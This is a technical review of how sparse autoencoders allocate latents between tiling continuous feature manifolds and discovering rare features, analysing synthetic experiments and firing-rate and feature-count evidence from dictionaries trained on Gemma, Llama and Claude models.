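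$$(1-r)^2 + \lambda r$$

This is lowest at $r = 1 - \lambda/2$, where it equals

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 = \lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

For λ = 0.1, the loss floor is 0.0975, the same as for a discrete feature with its own latent. On a sphere, only an infinitely fine tiling reaches this floor everywhere. The decoder's bias cannot lower the floor, because moving the centre towards some points moves it away from the opposite points.

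This leaves little loss for tiling to remove on the circle. The table gives the lowest loss possible with evenly spaced latents and the best activations. A real one-layer encoder has a slightly higher loss on the tiled circles.

| Latents on the circle | Total loss | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1224 | 0.0249 |
| 8 | 0.1026 | 0.0051 |
| 24 | 0.0980 | 0.0005 |

From 8 to 24 latents, the part of the loss above the floor falls by a factor of 9.5. This is a slope of about 2, which matches the geometric prediction for a one-dimensional curve. The total loss falls by less than 5 per cent, a slope of 0.04.

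Zaher and colleagues give a general formula for this effect. Write the loss as a constant floor $B$ plus a removable part $R(n)$ that falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The slope measured between two widths $n_1$ and $n_2$ is then

$$\beta - \frac{1}{\ln(n_2/n_1)}\,\ln\frac{1 + B/R(n_2)}{1 + B/R(n_1)}$$

The measured slope understates β more when the floor is larger relative to the removable part. On the circle, the correction is about 2.0, which cancels nearly all of the true exponent.

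The slope of 0.05 for the larger spheres has the same problem. On the unit sphere in seven dimensions, a basis solution with 14 latents has a total loss of about 0.20, so tiling can remove only about half of it. Starting from that loss, a power law with slope 0.05 would reach the floor at about 30 million latents. The total loss therefore cannot follow a power law indefinitely.

As a rough check, if the removable half shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, the geometric prediction for the six-dimensional surface of that sphere, the total loss would be 0.152 at 100 latents and 0.109 at 10,000, giving a log-log slope of 0.07 between them. A measured slope of 0.05 is therefore compatible with an exponent several times larger for the removable part, the part that matters for allocation. Limited training may flatten the curve further, because with 10,000 latents, 25 million points give only about 2,500 per latent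 if one latent is active at a time.

Even with this correction, a dictionary whose features were like hollow spheres would be in the accumulation regime, though less deeply, because an exponent of 1/3 is below an α of 0.5. At that α, the number of features found would grow as $N^{0.89}$ instead of $N^{0.70}$.

### Why a varying radius stops the tiling

Michaud and colleagues attribute the plateau in thick shells to a basis solution. But the L1 penalty should still favor tiling there, because a latent aligned with a vector reduces the penalty by the same proportion whether the vector is long or short. The encoder prevents fine tiling because it cannot produce the necessary activations.

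In a tiling, each latent must stay off over most of the shape. A ReLU latent achieves this with a negative bias. Its activation is

$$\max(0,\; g\,r\cos t - b)$$

where $r$ is the length of the point, $t$ the angle between the point and the latent's direction, $g$ the encoder's gain and $-b$ its bias. Suppose a latent should switch on within 15 degrees of its direction on the unit circle and reach 0.95 at the centre of its arc. It then needs a gain of about 28 and a bias of about −27. At radius 0.5 this latent never switches on. At radius 2 its activation at the centre of the arc is about 29, when the right value would be about 2.

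Only a bias near zero gives the right activation at every radius, and a latent with no bias is active over half the circle. In the basis solution with four latents, the activations sum on average to 1.27 times the radius. The average is the same with any larger even number of evenly spaced half-circle latents, because each latent is active as often as before but contributes a smaller share. Adding such latents therefore doesn't reduce the loss once the basis is complete.

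JumpReLU latents fail for a related reason. Above its threshold, such a latent can have the right activation at every radius, but its threshold corresponds to a different angle at each radius. A latent that covers 15 degrees on either side at radius 1 covers 61 degrees at radius 2 and stays off at radius 0.5. Twenty-four such latents would make the reconstruction at radius 2 nearly six times too long.

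The JumpReLU runs flattened at about two latents per dimension, as the ReLU runs did, but they are less independent evidence than they seem. JumpReLU autoencoders usually penalize the number of active latents. These runs instead penalized the hyperbolic tangent of a tenth of each activation. For activations up to 2, this differs from an L1 penalty with weight 0.1 by little more than 1 per cent, so the runs tested a different encoder under almost the same penalty.

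TopK autoencoders should behave differently, because they have no fixed threshold. If the encoder has no bias, doubling the length of a point doubles every output, so the same latents stay in the top k. A latent can then cover a narrow sector at every radius, with an activation proportional to the radius. This is a prediction, since Michaud and colleagues trained no TopK autoencoders on their shells. Their best argument against harmful tiling relies on encoders with fixed thresholds, so it may not carry over to TopK.

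The two radius settings are also far apart, with the radius either constant or varying fourfold. The latent from the 15-degree example stops firing if the radius drops by 4 per cent, while one that covers 45 degrees on either side works down to a radius of 0.71. Moderate variation in radius would therefore probably rule out fine tiling but still allow coarse tiling, so the curve would flatten somewhere between two latents per dimension and several thousand latents.

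Michaud and colleagues also say they do not know what happens when a manifold has few intrinsic dimensions but ripples through many others. A wavy line that passes through 100 dimensions would need about 200 latents for a basis solution, many of them active at once. Tiling could achieve a lower loss there, even if the radius varied.

### Forty-eight shapes in one dictionary

An autoencoder trained on a real network has to represent many features at once. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 48 known shapes, with six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same typical length so that none would dominate the loss. Each data vector is the sum of points from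 four randomly chosen shapes plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders on two million such vectors. Each autoencoder had 512 latents, and the number of active latents, $k$, ranged from 3 to 25.

They distinguish three ways in which latents can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point, using no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. This is close to the basis solution. In shattering, the latents divide the manifold into nearly separate patches, with one or a few active at each point. This is the purest form of tiling. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and neighbouring points share many of them, but the manifold as a whole uses far more latents than it has dimensions.

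To tell these cases apart from activations alone, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It assigns a coupling to every pair of latents. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together after the model has accounted for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The average sign of the couplings within a group, $\rho$, runs from −1 to +1 and is compared with a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

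| Regime | Latents in the group | Average sign of couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about one per dimension | at least $\tau$ |
| Shattering | many more | at most $-\tau$ |
| Dilution | many more | between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ |

These definitions do not fit a basis solution with non-negative activations very well. On a circle, such a solution has four latents, twice as many as the definition of capture allows. Opposite latents are never active together, while the other four pairs often are, so two of the six couplings are negative and four are positive, which makes $\rho$ one third. Whether that counts as capture depends on $\tau$, so some of what looks like dilution by this measure could be an ordinary basis solution.

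Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture occurs. The theorem assumes, among other things, that no two decoder directions have a cosine similarity above $1/(2k-1)$, where $k$ is here the number of dimensions of the manifold's subspace. For a circle the limit is 1/3. Neighbouring latents in a tiling with 15-degree steps have a similarity of 0.97, so the theorem excludes such a tiling by assumption and can't be used to show that it is absent. The theorem also concerns an idealised decoder that may use negative coefficients.

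### The order of the three regimes

The paper is inconsistent about which regime lies in the middle. According to the caption of its main synthetic figure, the autoencoder passes from shattering at low $k$ to capture at intermediate $k$ and dilution at high $k$. But in the main text, dilution is the intermediate regime, between capture and shattering. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the paper, also places dilution "conceptually in between".

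The text and the summary order the regimes by how much different points on a manifold share their active latents, from hardly at all in shattering to partly in dilution and completely in capture. The caption instead orders them by $k$, which puts dilution last. (It calls a rising $k$ "increasing sparsity", although more active latents make a code less sparse.) The order by $k$ is the relevant one for training, because allowing more active latents can take an autoencoder past capture into dilution.

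The values of $k$ at which the paper finds capture are hard to reconcile. One measure, a restricted $R^2$, is how well a few latents reconstruct each shape. These are the latents whose decoder directions best span the shape, and there are about as many of them as its subspace has dimensions. This score peaks near $k = 4$, but the couplings form clean blocks, one for each shape, at a $k$ of about 8 to 16.

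A simple count favours the higher range of $k$. The shapes occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, and a basis solution uses about one active latent per dimension, so an input with four shapes needs ten or eleven active latents. With $k = 4$, each shape gets one on average, which should produce shattering. The score may peak there because it is computed from only a few latents per shape. When a larger $k$ spreads the same point over more latents, the score falls even if the whole code reconstructs the point well.

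The evidence for a decline below the peak is also thin, because the only smaller value tested was $k = 3$, where three active latents have to represent four shapes. The caption describes latents at low $k$ as "broadly shared" among shapes, which doesn't match the definition of shattering, where each latent has its own patch of one shape. I trust the benchmark as evidence for a capture range and for the drift into dilution at high $k$, but not for a separate shattering phase.

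The couplings were also useful outside the capture range. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents with strong positive or negative couplings and recovered the shapes without being told which latents belonged together, although the groups began to fragment at high $k$. They then applied the method to a language model.

The benchmark has only one dictionary width, so it cannot measure $L(n)$ or β. All 48 shapes are equally common, so there are no rare features for the autoencoder to fail to learn. Latents are not scarce either, because the 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total and a basis solution for every shape would take about 252 of the 512 latents. By the paper's definition, superposition begins only when the subspaces' total dimension exceeds the 128 dimensions of the space. The total here is just below that, so the subspaces overlap only because their orientations are random.

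### Dimension and curvature varied separately

In language models, activations with a higher intrinsic dimension also tend to be more strongly curved, so observation alone cannot separate the two effects. Zaher and colleagues constructed manifolds in which they could. With $m$ as the intrinsic dimension, they drew a point $z$ from an $m$-dimensional cube and mapped it into a 128-dimensional space:

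$$x(z) = Uz + \frac{a}{16} \sum_{j=1}^{256} v_j \cos(w_j \cdot z + \phi_j)$$

The first term lays the cube flat in the larger space. The second bends it with 256 random waves, each along its own random direction $v_j$. The amplitude $a$ controls the curvature, and $a = 0$ leaves the manifold flat.

They generated 150 manifolds with $m$ between 4 and 16 and $a$ between about 0.3 and 5, including 13 flat ones as controls. For each manifold they trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents at five widths from 256 to 4,096. Training stopped when the error improved by less than 1 per cent over four checks, when it fell below 0.001, or after 20,000 steps. The same rule applied at every width, so a planned difference in training time between narrow and wide dictionaries cannot explain a slope.

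For each manifold they recorded how fast the error fell with width and how much error remained at 4,096 latents. They then asked how much of the variation between manifolds dimension and curvature could explain. This part of the analysis covers only the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, because in lower dimensions 32 active latents are enough to cover both the flat directions at a point and all the directions in which the surface bends away from them. An $m$-dimensional manifold has $m$ flat directions and at most $m(m+1)/2$ bending directions, so the total is at most 27 for $m = 6$ and 35 for $m = 7$.

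| Share of variation explained ($R^2$) | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Dimension accounts for most of the differences in rate, consistent with the geometric argument that β is $c/m$. Curvature matters most for the remaining error, but dimension alone explains nearly a quarter and another quarter is unexplained. These shares depend on the ranges chosen. Amplitude varied about sixteenfold and dimension only from 7 to 16, and widening either range would probably raise that variable's share.

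The flat controls had errors below 0.00002. A basis solution for a flat manifold of at most 16 dimensions needs no more than 32 latents, so the limit of 32 active latents is more than enough. The curved manifolds are close to the rippling case that Michaud and colleagues left open, because the waves can spread a manifold with few intrinsic dimensions across all 128 dimensions. A basis solution would then need more than 32 active latents.

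Zaher and colleagues use the error at 4,096 latents as a proxy for a loss floor and say that it is not a limit at infinite width. But in an appendix, they argue that curvature would still cause some error even if latents became dense on the manifold. This cannot be true in general, because the infinitely wide autoencoder that Gao and colleagues described needs only one active latent to reconstruct each point.

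In practice the distinction may matter little. If 4,096 latents are spread evenly over a cube, there are about 3.3 along each dimension when the cube has seven dimensions, and only 1.7 when it has 16. That is too few for a fine tiling, so the error seems to level off long before it reaches a floor. For the same reason, the measured rates may differ from the $c/m$ that holds for very small cells. They also come from fits without a floor, so they understate how fast the removable part of the error falls, as the slopes on hollow spheres do.

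### How far the experiments agree

The experiments differ in most of the choices that could affect the answer:

| | Michaud and colleagues | Bhalla and colleagues | Zaher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity rule | L1 or nearly L1 penalty | TopK, 3 to 25 active | TopK, 32 active |
| Shapes per autoencoder | one | 48, four on each input | one |
| Width | up to about 10,000 | 512 | 256 to 4,096 |
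| $L(n)$ measured | yes, including the penalty | no | yes, reconstruction error only |

Even so, the results agree on when extra latents are useful. They do little when the sparsity rule lets an autoencoder easily use a basis for the whole space that a shape occupies, as in the thick shells and on the flat controls. They continue to lower the loss when the rule discourages or prevents using a basis. The L1 penalty does this on hollow spheres, and the limit of 32 active latents does it on the rippling manifolds. In the benchmark with 48 shapes, the couplings fit this pattern because the clean blocks appear at about the $k$ that a basis solution would need.

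Both studies that varied the width also found that the manifold's dimension matters. The loss kept falling up to 10,000 latents only on the high-dimensional hollow spheres, and dimension was the main predictor of how fast the loss fell on the curved manifolds.

The synthetic experiments do not establish the size of β for a realistic feature. The value of 0.05 comes from shapes with a constant radius and includes the L1 floor. The rates for the curved manifolds assume that 32 active latents represent a single manifold. In a dictionary for a language model, 32 active latents have to cover everything in the activation vector, so one manifold would get only a few of them, and its loss curve could be quite different.

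None of the runs tests the allocation itself. An autoencoder trained on a single shape has nothing else to allocate latents to, and the 48 shapes in the benchmark are equally common. A direct test would combine one common manifold with thousands of discrete features whose frequencies follow a known power law, train dictionaries of increasing width, and count the latents allocated to the manifold. Varying the manifold's dimension and radius could also show whether the switch between regimes occurs where β equals α.

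## Signs of tiling in dictionaries trained on real networks

Evidence of tiling in trained dictionaries is indirect and comes from the firing rates of the latents, the arrangement of the decoder directions, and a few features whose shape researchers already know.

### Estimates of α from firing rates

Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents in two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire, and fitted a power law between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. On a log-log plot, the slope is −0.74 for the dictionary with 16,384 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,768. They write that these slopes would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if every latent stood for one feature.

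The published range for α, 0.5 to 0.7, doesn't follow from the slopes. In the model, the $i$-th feature occurs in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the log-log slope is $-(1+\alpha)$. Slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 therefore give α values of −0.26 and −0.43. An α of 0.5 to 0.7 would need slopes of −1.5 to −1.7. The published range seems to come from removing the slopes' minus signs without subtracting 1.

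If the discrepancy stands, the measurement is evidence against the worry, because a negative α is below any positive β. Both dictionaries would then be in the discovery regime, however slowly the loss on a manifold falls. Even with the β of 0.05 from the hollow spheres, the formula for the share of latents that find new features gives 30 per cent for the first dictionary and 46 per cent for the second.

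But a slope this shallow can't hold at every rank. The frequencies would sum to infinity, so the average activation vector would contain infinitely many features. Either the list of features ends or the frequencies fall more steeply among rarer features. If the list ends after $F$ features, the loss from the missing ones is proportional to $F^{0.26} - N^{0.26}$, which falls more and more steeply on a log-log plot as $N$ approaches $F$. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured flatten instead.

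Other dictionaries give steeper slopes. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, increasing $k$ from 64 to 256 in proportion to the width. On 100,000 unseen tokens, the firing rates in the middle of the ranking fell with slopes between −1.00 and −1.20, which puts α between 0 and 0.2.

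They also ranked the latents by mean squared activation, which combines how often a latent fires with how strongly. This is closer to the quantity in the allocation model, because a latent that is the only one representing a feature reduces the error by roughly that much. The slopes were similar, −1.03 to −1.27, though the power law fitted less well.

Ayonrinde examined open dictionaries from Gao and colleagues and found that the firing rates follow Zipf's law closely between ranks 100 and 20,000. For activations of the size found in GPT-2 small, the fitted exponent was about 1.0, so α is about zero.

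In both studies the rarest latents fire less often than the fitted curve predicts. The features themselves may become rare faster at that end of the ranking, which would raise α in the part that determines behavior at large widths. Ayonrinde instead proposes that a latent that seldom fires receives few training updates, so it becomes less useful and fires even less. The tail would then reflect the training procedure and be weak evidence about the features.

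The exponents are larger for image models, but they come from a different kind of count. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) measured the share of images in which each latent fires, and found exponents between 1.20 and 2.32 on seven datasets. This measure counts a latent once per image, however many parts of the image activate it. Some of the datasets are also narrow, such as collections of birds, cars or flowers, and many latents probably have little to respond to in them.

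| Dictionaries | Slope of the ranking | α if each latent is one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,384 latents (Michaud and colleagues) | −0.74 | −0.26 |
| Gemma Scope, 32,768 latents (Michaud and colleagues) | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| TopK, Gemma 2 2B (Peter and Søgaard) | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0 to 0.2 |
| TopK, GPT-2 size (Ayonrinde) | about −1.0 | about 0 |
| Image model, counted per image (*Visual Words Meet BM25*) | −1.20 to −2.32 | 0.2 to 1.3 |

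None of the language-model dictionaries supports an α of 0.5. The value of α affects the manifold dimension at which accumulation begins. With $c = 2$, this threshold is four dimensions when α is 0.5 and ten when α is 0.2.

The column on the right still assumes that latents match features one to one, which the data contradict. If they did, a wider dictionary would add latents at the end of the ranking and leave the slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 unchanged. But the wider Gemma Scope dictionary has the shallower slope, and Peter and Søgaard also saw the slopes flatten with width. Michaud and colleagues name absorption, latents for combinations of features, and tiling as possible distortions. Tiling would flatten the ranking because it divides a common feature among many latents that each fire less often. A shallow slope could therefore be the result of tiling, and α could be higher than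 the table suggests.

Michaud and colleagues offer a second guess about α, which they call highly speculative. A language model's loss falls as a power law in its number of parameters, and two published measurements of the exponent are 0.07 and 0.34. If features correspond to the quanta, or skills, of the earlier scaling model, α should lie in the same range.

Nobody has shown that features and quanta are the same thing. The guess also assumes that every quantum takes up about the same number of parameters, since the exponents describe loss against parameters. The allocation model weakens the inference further, because when capacity can go either to new skills or to refining old ones, the measured exponent is the smaller of the network's α and β. An exponent of 0.07 or 0.34 would then be only a lower limit on α.

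### What accumulation would do to firing rates

The allocation model also predicts how the ranking should look if latents have piled up on common manifolds, a prediction that Michaud and colleagues do not draw. Suppose feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and its $n_i$ latents divide the manifold evenly, with one active at a time. Each latent then fires on a share $r_i = p_i/n_i$ of inputs. The best allocation makes $n_i$ proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, so

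$$r_i \propto p_i^{\,1-\frac{1}{1+\beta}} = p_i^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}} \propto i^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{1+\beta}}$$

When β is small, the exponent is close to zero and nearly all latents fire about equally often. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, latents on the most common feature fire only 1.6 times as often as latents on the thousandth most common.

The ranking of latents is even flatter, because thousands of latents for the most common feature fill the first ranks and fire at the same rate. The table shows how much the firing rate should fall between the 100th and the 10,000th latent in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, if α is 0.5 and every feature has the same β.

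| β | Regime | Fall in firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | accumulation | 1.1-fold |
| 0.25 | accumulation | 2.2-fold |
| 0.45 | accumulation | 6.6-fold |
| 0.6 | discovery | 17-fold |
| 1 | discovery | about 150-fold |
| one latent per feature | discovery | 1,000-fold |

The slope of −0.74 corresponds to a 30-fold fall, and the slope of −0.57 in the wider dictionary to a 14-fold fall. A dictionary deep in the accumulation regime would look very different. If α is 0.5, the 30-fold fall matches a β of about 0.7, which is in the discovery regime but fairly close to its edge.

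α is uncertain, but we can estimate how large it would have to be for accumulation to produce such a fall. For a given β, accumulation gives the steepest ranking at the borderline, where α equals β. Even there, the 30-fold fall in the narrower dictionary needs a β of about 0.8, and the 14-fold fall in the wider one needs about 1.3. Accumulation requires α to be larger than β, so α would have to exceed those values too. The guess from language-model scaling is far lower, though it sets no upper limit. Slopes near −1, as in the TopK dictionaries, mean a hundredfold fall over two powers of ten and are even harder to reconcile with dictionary-wide accumulation.

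The derivation assumes that inputs are spread evenly over each manifold, but real inputs won't be. A manifold for years probably has many more inputs near the present than in the ninth century. The equal-gain condition applies to regions of one manifold as it does to separate features, so regions with more inputs get more latents, which partly evens out the firing rates. If one region gets 100 times as many inputs as another, its latents fire 2.5 times as often when β is 0.25 and 1.2 times as often when β is 0.05. Uneven inputs alone would therefore not turn a flat ranking of firing rates into a 30-fold fall. Overlap between latents also has little effect if about the same number are active on every manifold, because it multiplies all the rates by the same factor.

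A more serious limit is that the test assumes tiling everywhere, so it could easily miss one heavily tiled manifold in a dictionary whose other latents serve discrete features. For example, a manifold present on every token might have 3,000 latents, one active at a time, each firing on about 0.03 per cent of tokens. If the dictionary has 16,384 latents, 80 of them active on an average token, and the other latents follow a slope of −0.74, then the 10,000th latent still fires on about 0.2 per cent of tokens. All 3,000 of the manifold's latents would rank beyond 10,000, outside the range that Michaud and colleagues fitted. The fitted slope would be the same even though almost a fifth of the dictionary described a single feature.

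Tiles inside the fitted range could also go unnoticed. On a logarithmic axis, a flat stretch from rank 7,000 to rank 10,000 takes up less than a tenth of the distance between ranks 100 and 10,000. The steep drop at the end of the rankings in the two TopK studies is equally compatible with a block of rarely firing tiles and with the undertrained latents that Ayonrinde describes.

### Latents that point the same way

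Fine tiling should also give neighbouring latents similar decoder directions. When 24 latents cover a circle, each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its neighbours. Michaud and colleagues therefore computed the similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the closest other direction in the dictionary, using Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Most latents have a nearer neighbour than they would if their directions were random. Among 262,144 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, a vector's nearest neighbour would typically have a similarity of about 0.1. But few latents are near-duplicates. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents have a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these pairs in one dictionary with 262,144 latents. In every pair, the neighbour did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens, so it can't be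 covering part of a manifold.

Oddly, however, many of the surviving partners fire on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues speculate that the autoencoder may have begun to tile a manifold there during training, then lost one latent of each pair when the two came too close, since this reduces the number of active latents. They have no explanation they are confident in.

Inception-v1, an image classifier, gave a different result. Michaud and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and 7,680 latents on one of its layers, and a meaningful fraction of the latents had a very close neighbour. Tiling would produce this, but so would duplication. Two identical latents that each supply half of an activation give the same reconstruction and L1 penalty as one latent that supplies all of it, whereas a penalty on the number of active latents would be larger for the pair.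 The contrast between the two models may therefore come from the loss functions as much as from the features. Duplicates fire on the same images while tiles fire on neighbouring ones, so comparing when the latents fire would help to separate the two explanations.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour rises as dictionaries grow and falls as more latents are allowed to be active at once. The paper uses this average as a proxy for feature splitting, but tiling would also raise it. Adding random directions to a space of fixed size would raise it slightly too.

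The cosine check can miss tiling on high-dimensional manifolds, which is where the allocation model predicts trouble. A similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees. Evenly spread latents reach that spacing when there are 26 of them on a circle, about 240 on the surface of an ordinary ball, and roughly 700,000 on the six-dimensional surface of a sphere in seven dimensions. If 10,000 latents spread evenly over that six-dimensional surface, the closest neighbours have a similarity of about 0.88, and with 1,000 latents it is about 0.74. Thousands of latents could therefore accumulate on one high-dimensional manifold without producing any near-duplicates. The check works well for circles and other curves, which should saturate quickly anyway.

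Bhalla and colleagues took the three latents that best represent each of three known concepts in a language model (colours, days and temperature). Measures of joint activity separated the latents by concept, but decoder similarity did not, even though the manifolds are simple. Latents that cover separate stretches of a manifold need not point in similar directions, since the manifold may bend a long way between them, and latents that form a basis may be nearly perpendicular.

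*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries and reports that, above 0.5, the cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions predicts well how similarly the latents fire, with an $R^2$ of 0.87. A close pair is therefore good evidence that the latents are related, but finding no close pairs is weak evidence against tiling.

### Known manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B

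Bhalla and colleagues also counted how many latents a dictionary uses for each of nine concepts that vary continuously, including age, temperature, colour, geographical position, days, years and sentence length. They wrote prompts in which only one quantity changes, such as a sentence that gives the outside temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19. In the activations, temperature and age lie along lines, the days form a circle, the years form a helix, and the colours form a curved bowl with hue running around it.

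They trained dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, with five architectures: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries together. For every concept they computed the same restricted $R^2$ as in their synthetic benchmark, adding latents one at a time. Averaged over manifolds and architectures, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the manifold's subspace. They conclude that the dictionaries are in the dilution regime, where many overlapping latents share one manifold.

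In Goodfire's temperature example, a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the line and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. On the circle of days, different latents fire in different regions, and the shape of the regions depends on the architecture. TopK latents divide the space by angle, as expected given that they have no fixed threshold, while L1 latents divide it with straight cuts.

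Years are divided in another way. Most dictionaries have some latents for the decade and others that fire every ten years, on a particular last digit. Ten latents for the digits and twenty for the decades could label 200 years, so a wider dictionary would gain little by assigning a latent to each year. This kind of fragmentation uses many more latents than the helix has dimensions, but it has a natural stopping point.

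The result is good evidence that manifolds are fragmented in real dictionaries. A basis solution would also use more latents than there are dimensions, but the latents Bhalla and colleagues describe are clearly local. The result doesn't show that latents accumulate, meaning that the number of latents on a manifold keeps growing as the dictionary grows. If the days of the week use 40 latents in a dictionary of 32,768 and still 40 in one of 65,536, they take up a smaller share of the larger dictionary and do no harm. If the number grows with every doubling of the width, fewer latents may be left for rarer features. An average over both widths looks much the same in the two cases.

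Splitting the average by width would not settle the matter either, because the mix of architectures also changes with width. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only dictionaries that explain more than 85 per cent of the variance. By their list, 9 of the narrower dictionaries and 7 of the wider ones meet this threshold, and none of the wider ones is TopK or BatchTopK.

Some wider dictionaries also explained less variance than narrower ones of the same type. For TopK with 128 active latents, variance explained fell from 0.861 at 32,768 latents to 0.848 at 65,536. The best possible wide dictionary should do at least about as well as a narrow one, since it can include the same latents and leave the rest almost unused. Training evidently did not reach the optimum that the allocation model assumes.

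If each of the nine manifolds used 100 latents, together they would take up less than 3 per cent of the narrower dictionary. Most of the nine are lines or curves. The geometric estimate of β for these is about 2, far above any estimate of α for language models, so they are the manifolds least likely to cause accumulation. Researchers study them because they are easy to parametrise with a list of prompts.

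### A curve that three dictionaries tile alike

One study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), compared the tiling of a single manifold across dictionary widths. It examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires the model to track the number of characters since the last break. The study used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents.

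Ten latents represent the character count. Each is active over a range of positions, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap and grow wider towards the end of the line. Two or three latents are active at a time. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variation. The ten latents reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks where it passes a latent's direction. A basis for the six dimensions would need about twelve latents, with more of them active at once, so tiling doesn't require extra width here.

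Gurnee and colleagues then compared dictionaries of three sizes and found latents with very similar ranges at each size. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, fixes where the first range begins and so anchors the rest. They cite the concern about ever finer tiling and conclude that such tiling "does not occur in this setting".

This is the most direct observation available of what happens to a real manifold as the dictionary grows, and it favours the harmless case. But the setting is an easy one because the curve has only one intrinsic dimension. The geometric estimate of β is therefore 2, or 4 if neighbouring latents combine to follow the bends, and at either value the model predicts that the number of latents on the curve should grow very slowly with width.

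The dictionaries also contain some splitting that the similar ranges don't show. Gurnee and colleagues found three latents active over nearly the same stretch, roughly 20 to 45 characters. One fires whatever the line width, the second fires more on long lines, and the third fires more near the end of the line. If further latents divided the count by line width, the dictionary would be tiling a two-dimensional surface of count and line width instead of a curve. With $c = 2$, β would then fall to 1, which is still above the α implied by any of the language-model rankings. A manifold that combined many such variables would have a much lower β, but no one has yet tracked one through dictionaries of increasing size.

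## Counting features with growing dictionaries

Most estimates of how many features a language model has start from a dictionary. Researchers widen it, look at what the new latents respond to, and check which known concepts still have no latent. If latents match features one to one, the working latents give a minimum count, and the missing concepts show how much remains to be found. Tiling makes that minimum unreliable because several latents can cover a single feature.

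### The concept test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. On a sample of ten million tokens, about 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest dictionary never activated, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so the number of live latents grew only 11-fold while the width grew 32-fold. The allocation model assumes an optimal dictionary with no dead latents, so $N$ in its formulas is best read as the number of live latents.

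Even the count of live latents is approximate. A latent that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has a 61 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of ten million, so some latents counted as dead may represent very rare concepts.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave Claude a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then explained what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations was mainly about the concept or part of it. Claude can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60 per cent of the boroughs had a latent in the largest dictionary.

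The researchers then compared this with how common the concepts are. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing single-word names with few other meanings. They counted each name in text similar to the dictionaries' training data, though the counts are rough because a search for "lead" also finds the verb. For each dictionary, they found the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent. This threshold was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They inferred that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have its own latent.

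A dictionary can represent a concept without a dedicated latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for New York State would together identify New York City. They also trained the dictionaries on text much like Claude's training data, so they could not tell whether a rare concept is missing because there was too little of it in the dictionaries' training data or in Claude's.

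### Features too rare to find

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah argues that the missing features may far outnumber those found. One dictionary had resolved 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also knows small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about which streets cross. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, so Olah expects at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. A similar argument applies to people, since Claude knows who Olah is but no dictionary was close to having a latent for him. Memorised passages of text might add many more features.

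Olah calls these features the "dark matter" of neural networks. They may be the vast majority of all features, though less important individually. Without far more efficient methods, it may be impossible to find features rarer than some limit.

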